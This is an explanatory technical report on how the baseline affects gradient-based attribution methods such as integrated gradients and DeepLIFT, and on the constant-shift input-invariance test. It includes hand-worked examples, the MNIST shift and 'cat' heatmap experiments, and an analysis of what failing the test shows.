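# Input invariance and the choice of baseline in gradient-based attribution

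## How gradient-based attribution works and where the baseline enters

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model. Suppose a network takes a photograph and returns a score for the label "fireboat". An attribution method assigns each pixel in that photograph a number, which is positive if the pixel raised the score, negative if it lowered the score, and near zero if it made little difference. For a model that rates loan applications, the features would be income, age and debts. Gradient-based methods compute these numbers from the network's derivatives, which deep-learning software calculates quickly because training relies on them.

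Most gradient-based attribution methods compare the input with a second input, called the baseline, such as a black image, an average loan applicant or a row of zeros. The attributions depend on the baseline, which causes two problems. Adding a constant to every input can change the attributions, even if the network is adjusted so that all its predictions stay the same. Choosing a different baseline will usually change them too, even if the data stay the same.

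A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a single number, f(x). If the network has many outputs, such as one per label, the user picks one to be f(x). An attribution is a list of d numbers, one per feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that users want to know which features mattered and by how much. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution at x relative to a baseline x′ as a vector whose i-th entry is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction. They argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The definition does not specify how to calculate a feature's contribution, and the methods below calculate it differently.

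### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the output changes with feature i when the other features are held fixed. This rate is useful, but it is a poor measure of how much the feature contributes to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

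To get from the rate to the amount, one multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The result is gradient × input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, justify the product as a first-order Taylor approximation. The sum of the products is the change along the tangent to f at x between the origin and x, which approximates f(x) − f(0). Gradient × input therefore compares x with a baseline of all zeros, even though the user never specifies one.

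For a linear model the tangent is the model and the approximation is exact. Networks bend, mostly because of units such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU to show what can go wrong:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a model has a single feature, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. With an input of x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the feature accounts for the entire change in output, from 0 to 1. But the output is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × input is 2 · 0 = 0. This is called saturation, where the gradient is near zero because the output has levelled off, even though the feature matters.

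Removing features one at a time and measuring the change in output does not reliably solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the full DeepLIFT paper, describes a small network whose output stops growing once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. At (1, 1), both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, because the other input is enough to keep it at its maximum. Both methods therefore give each input a score of zero, although the two inputs together produced the whole output.

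Gradient × input can also err in the other direction. The same paper considers a single ReLU with a bias of −10 (a constant that the network adds before the nonlinearity), so f(x) = ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the output and the attribution are both 0. Just above it, at x = 10 + ε, the output is only ε but gradient × input is 10 + ε, so a tiny change in the input raises the attribution from 0 to more than 10. The attributions sum to the output only if the bias receives an attribution of −10.

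### Integrated gradients

Both failures come from taking the gradient at one point. Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, takes it everywhere along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α marks the position on the line, with α = 0 at the baseline and α = 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input. Sarpong and Commey call IG the most widely used of the methods that integrate gradients along a path.

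On the saturated network, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line, from x = 0 to x = 1, and 0 along the second half, from x = 1 to x = 2. The attribution is the average derivative, ½, times the change in the feature, 2. This gives 1, which equals the increase in the output.

That match is a general property. For any baseline, the IG attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. To see why it holds, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line. As α increases, feature i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

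g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The right side becomes a sum of d integrals, each of which is one feature's IG attribution. The equality still holds for networks with ReLU units as long as the line crosses the units' corners only at isolated points.

The proof of completeness does not require the line to be straight. Every path method is complete, by the fundamental theorem for line integrals (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*). Completeness therefore determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. The report discusses axiomatic arguments for the straight line much later.

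The sum of the attributions is also easy to misread. If the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues report for image networks and a black image, the attributions add up to nearly the whole score. They then look like shares of the score itself, although they still add up to the score minus the baseline output.

Attributions also depend on which output is decomposed. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that this limits the total attribution the features can share. For example, the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ is 0.5 at a baseline of (0, 0). At (100, 0), x₁ gets an attribution of 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is practically unchanged, so each feature gets 0.25, and the attribution to x₁ has halved although its value is the same. They recommend decomposing the sigmoid's input instead, which gives x₁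 an attribution of 100 in both cases.

In practice nobody solves the integral. The software takes m evenly spaced points on the line and averages the gradients there:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to add up the attributions, compare the sum with f(x) − f(x′), and use more steps if the two disagree. This tests the arithmetic well but can't show whether the baseline is a good choice, because the sum comes out right for every baseline. Sarpong and Commey observe that with a single step and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

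How much the extra steps improve the attributions depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues tested attributions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by erasing the highest-ranked pixels to turn one digit into another. IG did about as well as gradient × input, and IG with 10 intervals did about as well as IG with 5. They took this to mean that saturation and threshold jumps are uncommon on that dataset.

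### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT addresses the same failures without the repeated gradient computations. It replaces the derivative at each unit in the network with a ratio of finite changes.

DeepLIFT starts with two forward runs, one on the input and one on the baseline. Each unit's difference, written Δ, is its activation on the input minus its baseline activation. For an input feature, Δxᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ; for the output, Δf = f(x) − f(x′). DeepLIFT then divides Δf among the Δxᵢ so that the parts sum to Δf. The 2017 paper calls this requirement summation-to-delta, and it is equivalent to completeness.

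To carry the division through many layers, the method uses multipliers. If the difference Δx in one unit contributes an amount C to the difference Δy in another, the multiplier from x to y is C/Δx. It works like a slope, except that it covers the entire step from the baseline to the input. Multipliers obey a chain rule of their own. To get from a feature x through a layer of hidden units y₁, y₂, … to an output z, multiply along each route and add up the routes:

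m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z).

One backward pass through the network therefore yields a multiplier for every input feature, and multiplying it by Δxᵢ gives that feature's attribution.

The multiplier depends on the kind of unit. The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, because the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels. Each input's multiplier is therefore its weight wᵢ, and the bias receives no credit. The Rescale rule covers nonlinear units with a single input, such as the ReLU. It assigns the whole difference Δy to that input, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is nearly zero, this division becomes unstable, and the rule uses the ordinary derivative instead.

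In the saturated network, the ReLU's input is 1 − x, which goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, while its output goes from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so their product is 1 and the multiplier for x is also ½. The attribution to x is 2 · ½ = 1, the same as with IG.

A unit can also affect the output by being inactive. In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a hidden ReLU whose activation is 2 at a baseline of zeros and 0 when both inputs equal −1. When the unit is off, the gradients for both inputs are zero. But turning it off lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, and DeepLIFT attributes a third of that 0.4 drop to one input and two thirds to the other.

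The 2017 paper adds a rule called RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative differences separately so that inputs that cancel each other inside a unit both get credit. For min(x₁, x₂) with positive inputs and a baseline of zeros, Rescale and IG assign all the credit to the smaller input, whereas RevealCancel assigns half to each. In this report, "DeepLIFT" without a named rule means the Linear and Rescale rules.

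*MambaLIFT* (2026) extends these rules to VMamba, a newer image-recognition architecture. It still bases the attribution on the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

DeepLIFT and IG are closely related. Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule amounts to ordinary backpropagation in which a ratio of differences replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity. That ratio is the unit's average slope between its baseline input and its actual input. IG averages the gradient of the whole network along the line; DeepLIFT averages at each unit and then multiplies the averages together. A product of averages need not equal the average of the products, so the two methods can disagree. (For the same reason, two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT attributions, a matter for a later section.)

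In the experiments of Ancona and colleagues, the two methods mostly agreed very closely, except on networks that multiply activations with each other, such as LSTMs, which process text and other sequences. Their example is h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). If DeepLIFT handles the multiplication with its ordinary derivative, each feature gets 1, so the attributions sum to 2, twice the change they should account for.

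The 2016 preprint has a rule for products that corrects the total to 1, giving each feature ½. IG's attributions also add up to 1, but they are ¾ and ¼, even though the function, input and baseline are the same.

### One network worked by hand

The following network is small enough to compute on paper, and later sections return to it:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0).

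At the input, the ReLU receives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the output is 2. At the baseline, it receives −1, so the output is 0. A complete attribution must therefore sum to 2 − 0 = 2.

At (1, 1) the ReLU is on and the gradient is (2, 1). Both features equal 1, so the gradient × input attributions are also (2, 1). They add up to 3, one more than the output, because the method does not include the bias of −1.

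Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, which consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The ReLU's argument at each point is 3α − 1, which is positive only when α is greater than ⅓. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) for the first third of the line and (2, 1) for the rest, which averages to (4/3, 2/3). IG multiplies this average by the change in each feature, which is 1, so the attributions are also (4/3, 2/3).

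In DeepLIFT, the Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of ⅔, because its output rises by 2 (from 0 to 2) while its input rises by 3 (from −1 to 2). The Linear rule gives multipliers of 2 and 1 for the weighted sum. By the chain rule, the features have multipliers of 4/3 and 2/3. These are also the attributions, since each feature differs from its baseline by 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
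| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| IG | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

IG and DeepLIFT agree here because there is just one nonlinearity, so there are no averages to multiply together.

With one step, the finite sum gives attributions of (2, 1), the same as gradient × input. With 20 steps, the ReLU is on at 14 of the points, and the attributions are (1.4, 0.7). Their sum is 2.1, which is 5% too high. With 50 steps, the sum falls to 2.04.

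Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a baseline of zeros coincides with gradient × input when the nonlinearity passes through the origin and the network has no biases. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, a paper on attribution software for the language R, cite this proof but state only the condition on the nonlinearity. The example shows that this condition is not enough, since the ReLU passes through the origin but the two rows of the table differ. Without the bias of −1, both methods give (2, 1).

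### The two places where the baseline acts

IG and DeepLIFT compute each attribution as a difference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, times some kind of slope. The baseline x′ affects both the difference and the slope.

The baseline directly affects a feature's attribution through the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, which multiplies the slope. A feature at its baseline value therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the model does with it, as Lundstrom and colleagues note for IG. A feature far from its baseline value has its slope multiplied by a large number. In a linear model, the baseline affects attributions only through this difference, because the slope is the same everywhere.

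The baseline also affects attributions through the slope, though this is harder to see. It determines the region over which IG averages gradients and the starting activations from which DeepLIFT measures differences. In the worked example, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 1 for both features under all three methods, but gradient × input gives (2, 1) while the other two give (4/3, 2/3). The entire difference arises because gradient × input uses the slope only at the input, while IG and DeepLIFT also reflect the region near the baseline where the ReLU is off.

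*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) writes the DeepLIFT attribution of feature i as mᵢ(x, b) · (xᵢ − bᵢ), where b is the baseline and mᵢ is the multiplier. The baseline therefore affects both the multiplier and the difference. The paper then replaces the usual vector of zeros with an observed reference and leaves the propagation rules unchanged. Those rules do not determine which baseline to use, so the user supplies it.

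Users usually adopt a baseline rule, a procedure that produces the baseline, instead of choosing a new baseline for each input. The most common rule is to use all zeros, often simply because it is the software's default. In the innsight package, for example, IG and DeepLIFT use zeros unless the user specifies another baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which evaluates attribution methods on a simple chaotic system, uses the system's mean state. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters A, C, G and T (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) at every position. They also tried shuffling each sequence several times and averaging the attributions over the shuffled copies, so that different inputs had different baselines.

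The same rule can also give different baselines depending on how the data is recorded. An "all zeros" rule sets a temperature to the freezing point of water if the data is in degrees Celsius, but to absolute zero if it is in kelvin.

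## Input invariance and the constant-shift experiment

Converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to it. A network trained on Celsius data can make exactly the same predictions from kelvin data if its first layer is adjusted, but its attributions may still change if the baseline is all zeros. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built a test around this problem in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They use "saliency method" for any method that scores input features, including plain gradients and attribution methods.

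They argue that such a method should "mirror the sensitivity of the model with respect to transformations of the input", and they call this requirement input invariance. To put it more exactly, let T be a transformation of the inputs, let f₁ be the original model, and let f₂ be a copy adjusted so that f₂(T(x)) = f₁(x) for every input x. If A(f, x) is the list of scores that a method gives for model f at input x, input invariance requires that

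A(f₂, T(x)) = A(f₁, x).

If a transformation makes no difference to the predictions, in other words, it should make no difference to the explanations of those predictions.

Input invariance is different from implementation invariance, the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks computing the same function must receive the same attributions. That axiom does not apply to f₁ and f₂ because they compute different functions. Their outputs agree on matching inputs, such as 20 °C and 293.15 K, but for f₂, an input of 20 means 20 K, which is near absolute zero. A method such as IG with a zero baseline can therefore satisfy implementation invariance but fail input invariance.

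### How the biases absorb a shift

The test applies a constant shift, which adds the same vector m to every input in the dataset. The entries of m can differ from feature to feature, so m can itself be an image.

Take one unit in the first layer, with weights w and bias b. Before its nonlinearity, it computes w·x + b. Now add m to the input and change the bias to b − w·m. The unit computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

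which is the same number as before. If every first-layer unit gets this treatment, all the first-layer activations stay the same. The later layers then receive what they always received, and the output doesn't change either. The weights never change at all.

The gradients are also unchanged. The new model is f₂(z) = f₁(z − m), and differentiating both sides at z = x + m shows that the gradient of f₂ at the shifted input equals the gradient of f₁ at the original input x.

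Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, need another correction if they pad the image's edges with zeros, as many do. Suppose the shift adds the same number m to every pixel. A 3 × 3 filter centred on a corner pixel covers four real pixels and five padded ones. The shift changes only the four real pixels, but the new bias corrects for all nine, so the activations near the edges are wrong unless the padding value also changes from 0 to m. If m varies across the image, one bias per filter isn't enough, because w·m depends on the filter's position.

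The second network is a copy of the first with new biases and no retraining. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), which studies whether attackers can reconstruct training data from a trained network, makes the same bias change to a network trained on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. It justifies not retraining by claiming that training on shifted data from a correspondingly shifted starting point would lead to the same network. This is generally false for ordinary gradient descent. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies, so shifting the inputs changes the updates even when all the activations match. A network retrained on shifted data could end up with different weights, and its attributions could differ for that reason alone, a possibility that copying the weights rules out.

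### The worked network after a shift

The worked network is f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the input (1, 1). Shift every input by m = (−1, −1), so that the input becomes (0, 0). Here w·m = −3, so the bias goes from −1 to −1 + 3 = 2, and the new model is

f₂(z₁, z₂) = ReLU(2z₁ + z₂ + 2).

At (0, 0) its output is 2, as before, and its gradient is still (2, 1).

Gradient × input now multiplies this gradient by zeros and gives (0, 0). IG and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also give (0, 0), because the input equals the baseline. Completeness still holds, since the output minus the baseline output is 2 − 2 = 0.

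Shifting the baseline with the data, to (−1, −1), restores the original attributions. The new model's ReLU receives −2 − 1 + 2 = −1 at this baseline, just as the old one did at (0, 0). On the line from the baseline to the input, it receives 3α − 1 at position α, the same as before, so IG gives (4/3, 2/3). DeepLIFT gives the same result because the activations at the baseline and the input are also unchanged.

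| Method | Original network, baseline (0, 0) | Shifted network, baseline (0, 0) | Shifted network, baseline (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | no baseline setting |
| IG | (4/3, 2/3) | (0, 0) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (4/3, 2/3) | (0, 0) | (4/3, 2/3) |

In any network, a shift changes the gradient × input attribution of feature i by exactly mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For IG, shifting both the baseline and the input by m moves every point on the line between them by m and leaves the gradients along it unchanged. IG and DeepLIFT therefore pass the test whenever the baseline rule adds m to the baseline, and they can fail when it doesn't.

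Whether a method passes also depends on the transformation. If every input is doubled and the first-layer weights are halved to compensate, the worked network becomes ReLU(z₁ + ½z₂ − 1) with the input (2, 2), and its output is still 2. Its gradient falls from (2, 1) to (1, ½), but gradient × input is still (2, 1). A constant shift, by contrast, can change gradient × input but never changes the raw gradient.

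### The MNIST experiment

Kindermans and colleagues ran the shift test on the MNIST digits. Their network has three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each, and they trained it for 10 passes through the data. They call it a convolutional network but describe a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit connects to every unit in the layer below, so padding isn't an issue. The original network takes pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The copy takes values from −1 to 0, a shift of −1 at every pixel. Both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.

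They compared the heatmaps each method produced for the two networks. Raw gradients gave identical heatmaps, as they must, given the derivation. So did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which modify the backward pass to show which input pattern a network has detected. Guided Backprop applies additional ReLUs during the backward pass. PatternNet, from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), replaces the weights in that pass with directions learned from data. Neither method multiplies anything by the input, and both depend only on weights, learned directions and which units are on.

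Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues add that all three methods would fail if the two networks had different weights, even if the networks made identical predictions for every input. This is wrong for raw gradients, because a derivative depends on the function and not on the weights used to compute it. Kim (2026) makes this point in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, noting that rewriting a network's parameters without changing its function does not change its gradients with respect to the input.

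Gradient × input gave different heatmaps for the two networks, and so did IG with a zero baseline. In the original coding, zero is black, so gradient × input assigns exactly 0 to the black background and can only highlight the strokes of the digit. In the shifted coding, zero is white, so the white strokes get exactly 0 and each background pixel gets minus its gradient.

IG with a black baseline passed the input invariance test. This baseline sets every pixel to the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 in the original coding and −1 in the shifted one, so it moves by the same amount as the data.

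The experiment also covered deep Taylor decomposition, which starts with the output and divides it among the units below, layer by layer. If a unit has a score s, weights w and inputs x, its i-th input receives

sᵢ = s · wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) / (w·x),

where x₀ is a baseline for that unit. There are many ways to choose x₀. Setting it to zero gives a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method, and this version failed the test. The worked network shows why, if one counts the bias as an extra input that always equals 1. LRP gives the two features 2 and 1, and gives the bias −1. After the shift, the features get 0 and the bias gets 2. Deep Taylor decomposition passed with a different choice of x₀, called PatternAttribution.

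SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the attributions that an underlying method produces. It passed the input invariance test exactly when the underlying method did, because noise added to a shifted input is still centred on the shifted input.

Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT. The derivation is enough to show that the constant shift can change DeepLIFT's attributions when the baseline is zero, but not when the baseline also moves by m.

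The experiment is small, with one network and one dataset, and it compares pictures without reporting a numerical distance between them. These limitations matter less than usual for gradients, gradient × input and IG, because their results can be predicted algebraically and a larger sample could hardly overturn them. The limitations matter more for PatternAttribution, whose result can't be predicted this way.

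### Checkered squares and a cat

The black baseline passed because the shift was the same at every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues next added an image of checkered squares to every digit and adjusted the biases to compensate. IG failed with both the zero and black baselines, and the squares appeared in the heatmaps.

Suppose the squares add 0.5 to half the pixels and nothing to the rest. The smallest value in the dataset is still 0, so the "black" baseline stays at 0 everywhere. A background pixel inside one of the brighter squares now differs from the baseline by 0.5, and IG multiplies its average gradient by that difference. Before the shift, the difference was 0 and the pixel received no attribution. A baseline set to the smallest value at each pixel separately would have shifted with the data and passed the test.

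For their best-known demonstration, they drew a cat by hand and made it appear as the explanation of a digit. This takes only a line of algebra. Let ŝ be the heatmap that the attacker wants for a particular digit x̂, and let g be the gradient at x̂, which no shift can change. After a shift by m, gradient × input gives (x̂ᵢ + mᵢ) · gᵢ for pixel i. Setting this equal to ŝᵢ and solving for mᵢ gives

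mᵢ = ŝᵢ / gᵢ − x̂ᵢ.

In the worked network, suppose the attacker wants the attributions to be (0, 2), so that x₂ gets all the credit. The gradient is (2, 1) and the input is (1, 1), so m = (0/2 − 1, 2/1 − 1) = (−1, 1). The shifted input is (0, 2) and the new bias is 0. The output is still 2, and gradient × input gives (0, 2), as the attacker wanted.

On real images the formula can produce very large shifts, because it divides by gᵢ and many gradients are close to zero. Kindermans and colleagues therefore clipped each entry of m to the range from −0.3 to 0.3. This keeps the digit visible; they say the attribution would show only the cat without clipping. Clipping also weakens the attack. In the worked network it reduces the shift to (−0.3, 0.3), which moves the attributions from (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.3) instead of all the way to (0, 2).

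They designed the shift for gradient × input and for a single digit, but the cat also showed up in the heatmaps of LRP and of IG with zero and black baselines. These methods also multiply by the input value or by its distance from the baseline, so they carry the picture along. Only PatternAttribution gave the same heatmap as before. (Kindermans and colleagues write that all methods except PatternAttribution failed, but they mean the attribution methods in this comparison. Raw gradients would have passed.)

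| Method | Shift of −1 at every pixel | Checkered squares | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | same | not shown | not shown |
| Gradient × input | changed | changed | changed |
| IG, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| IG, black baseline | same | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP | changed | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution | same | same | same |

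An attacker would need to control both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases, and anyone looking at the heatmap would see the cat in it. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about text and audio models, where people can't check an attribution by eye. They suggest undoing the shift by normalising the data before computing attributions, for instance by subtracting the average training image, which also shifts by m. They don't regard this as a general solution, since other transformations would need other corrections.

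### Why PatternAttribution did not change

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues introduced PatternAttribution in the same paper as PatternNet. They begin by observing that the weights of a linear model don't show where its information comes from. In their example, the model has to recover a number y from two features. The first is y plus some interference ε, and the second is ε alone. The right weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second feature from the first cancels the interference. The second feature therefore has a large weight although it contains no information about y.

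If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the features are (2.5, 2), and gradient × input gives (2.5, −2). The sum is right, but most of it is interference that cancels. PatternAttribution gives (0.5, 0). It first estimates a pattern a, the direction in which the inputs vary when y varies:

a = cov[x, y] / var[y].

In this example a is (1, 0). The baseline is x₀ = x − a(w·x), the input with its estimated signal removed, so every unit gets its own baseline for every input. With this baseline the rule for dividing up a score simplifies to

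sᵢ = s · wᵢaᵢ.

The input x has dropped out, leaving the unit's score, weights and pattern, so a shift can affect the attributions only by changing the pattern. In a linear model, a shift can't change the pattern, because adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariance with anything. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues give this as the reason the method passed.

For units followed by a ReLU, however, the method uses a different formula:

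a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y])).

y is the unit's value before the ReLU, E is an average over all inputs, and E₊ is an average over only the inputs for which y is positive. The numerator looks like a covariance but mixes the two kinds of average. Changing x to x + m adds m·(E₊[y] − E[y]) to the numerator, which is zero only if the unit is always on.

The leftover term can be large. In the two-feature example, if y is 1 or −1 with equal probability and ε averages zero, the formula gives a₊ = (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. Shifting both features by −1 requires no change to the bias, since w·m = −1 + 1 = 0. But the numerator becomes (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1), and a₊ is now (0, −1). Multiplying a₊ by the weights gives (0, 1), so all the credit has moved to the second feature, which contains only interference.

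With the ReLU formula, PatternAttribution gives the same attributions after a constant input shift if the user keeps the patterns estimated on the original data, but its attributions can change if the user re-estimates the patterns on the shifted data. Only the first layer's patterns can be affected, because later layers receive the same activations. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues don't say which they did, but reusing the original patterns would explain their identical heatmaps.

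PatternAttribution still performed well when Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues tested it on VGG-16, an image classifier. They replaced patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the patches that had the highest attributions. The classifier's confidence fell much faster with PatternAttribution than with the other choices of x₀ they compared, including LRP's. The method requires estimating the patterns from training data, which took them three to four hours on four graphics processors.

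### Shift tests since then

Few researchers seem to have repeated the experiment, and work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns related tests. But Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, includes a version that shifts the inputs, compensates in the biases and checks whether the attributions stay the same. The default shift is −1, as on MNIST. Because the shift must be a single number, users have to write their own code to test the checkered-square or cat shifts, and a black baseline that follows the data's minimum would pass.

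Passing an invariance test is also weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that gave every input the same scores would pass any such test. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calls this trivial invariance and recommends also checking that the explanations are useful.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses a proof, not an experiment, to show that its explanations satisfy input invariance. Each explanation is a set of pixels that causes a classifier's decision, with no number attached to each pixel. The explanations are invariant because their definition refers only to the classifier's outputs and not to the exact pixel values. The proof covers only the definition, so a program that searched for such a set by painting over pixels in a fixed colour would still have to shift that colour along with the data.

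Other recent work changes the inputs in ways that a bias can't absorb. A geometric transformation of an image should move the explanation together with the object, and *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the classifier itself until it does. SHAP, a popular attribution method, replaces features with values from a background set of examples and averages the effects. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary choices in preparing tabular data, such as sorting ages into bins, can change which features SHAP ranks as important, and that someone could exploit this to hide discrimination.

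Binning discards information, unlike a constant shift. Two people aged 31 and 38 may give the model the same input afterwards, so no adjustment can restore every prediction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) keeps the model frozen and studies KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. It finds that binning the data in front of the model gives exactly the same attributions as leaving the model alone and binning both the explained input and the background examples. Similarly, in the shift test, IG gives the same attributions with a zero baseline after a shift by m as with the baseline −m before it. The paper also measures how much explanations vary between identical runs. For LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, some of the apparent effects of binning were no larger than this random variation. IG and DeepLIFT with a fixed baseline have no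 such randomness, so any change beyond rounding error comes from the shift.

The most similar recent experiment changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. In the attention layers of a language model, the query and key weights affect the output only through their product. Kim multiplied one set of weights by a number c and divided the other by c, which left every prediction unchanged but rescaled the gradients with respect to those weights. Engineers use such gradients to decide which parts of a model to remove. Kim used them to choose 22 attention heads to remove from each of two equivalent versions of a text classifier. The rankings differed on four of the heads, and the resulting models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

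## What failing the shift test shows

Kindermans and colleagues take the shift experiment as evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable. Their argument has three premises:

1. The shift leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.
2. A reliable explanation depends only on the model's behaviour.
3. The shift changes the attributions.

If all three premises are true, a method that fails the test is unreliable. The MNIST heatmaps showed that the third is true of IG with a zero baseline. The other two need closer examination.

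### What stays the same after a shift

The first premise is true of the whole system, which consists of preprocessing that turns a photograph into numbers and a network that turns those numbers into a score. The shift changes both parts, but the changes cancel, so every photograph gets the same score as before.

The premise is false for the network alone, because f₂(z) = f₁(z − m), so the two networks generally give different outputs for the same numbers. For example, an input of all zeros encodes a black image for the first MNIST network and a white image for the second.

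The second premise is doubtful because IG depends on the baseline as well as the model and the input. By completeness, its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. With a zero baseline, they add up to f₁(x) − f₁(0) for the original network and to f₂(x + m) − f₂(0) = f₁(x) − f₁(−m) for the shifted one. These totals usually differ because the user has compared the same photograph with two different images. In the worked network, the shift by (−1, −1) moved the input onto the baseline, so IG compared the input with itself and correctly returned (0, 0).

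So the attributions can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, without any error in the method. The second premise should be that a reliable explanation depends only on the model's behaviour and the comparison the user has chosen. The experiment then doesn't show that IG is unreliable, because the comparison changed too.

A heatmap doesn't show its baseline, so a user can misread it by wrongly assuming that the comparison is with a black image. This can happen whether or not the inputs have been shifted.

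Gradient × input is harder to defend because its formula fixes the baseline at zero. Replacing xᵢ with xᵢ − x′ᵢ would solve the problem, but the result would be a different method.

### Proof that moving the baseline restores the attributions

IG and DeepLIFT attributions stay the same when the data shift by m, the biases exactly offset the shift, and the baseline moves from x′ to x′ + m.

For IG, m cancels in the factor in front of the integral, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The integral is also unchanged, because every point on the line from the baseline to the input moves by m, and the gradient of f₂ at each new point equals the gradient of f₁ at the old one.

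For DeepLIFT, the new biases cancel m at the baseline as well as at the input. All activations are therefore unchanged in both forward runs, and so are the differences and multipliers that DeepLIFT computes from them. The differences in the input features are also unchanged, because subtracting the baseline from the input removes m.

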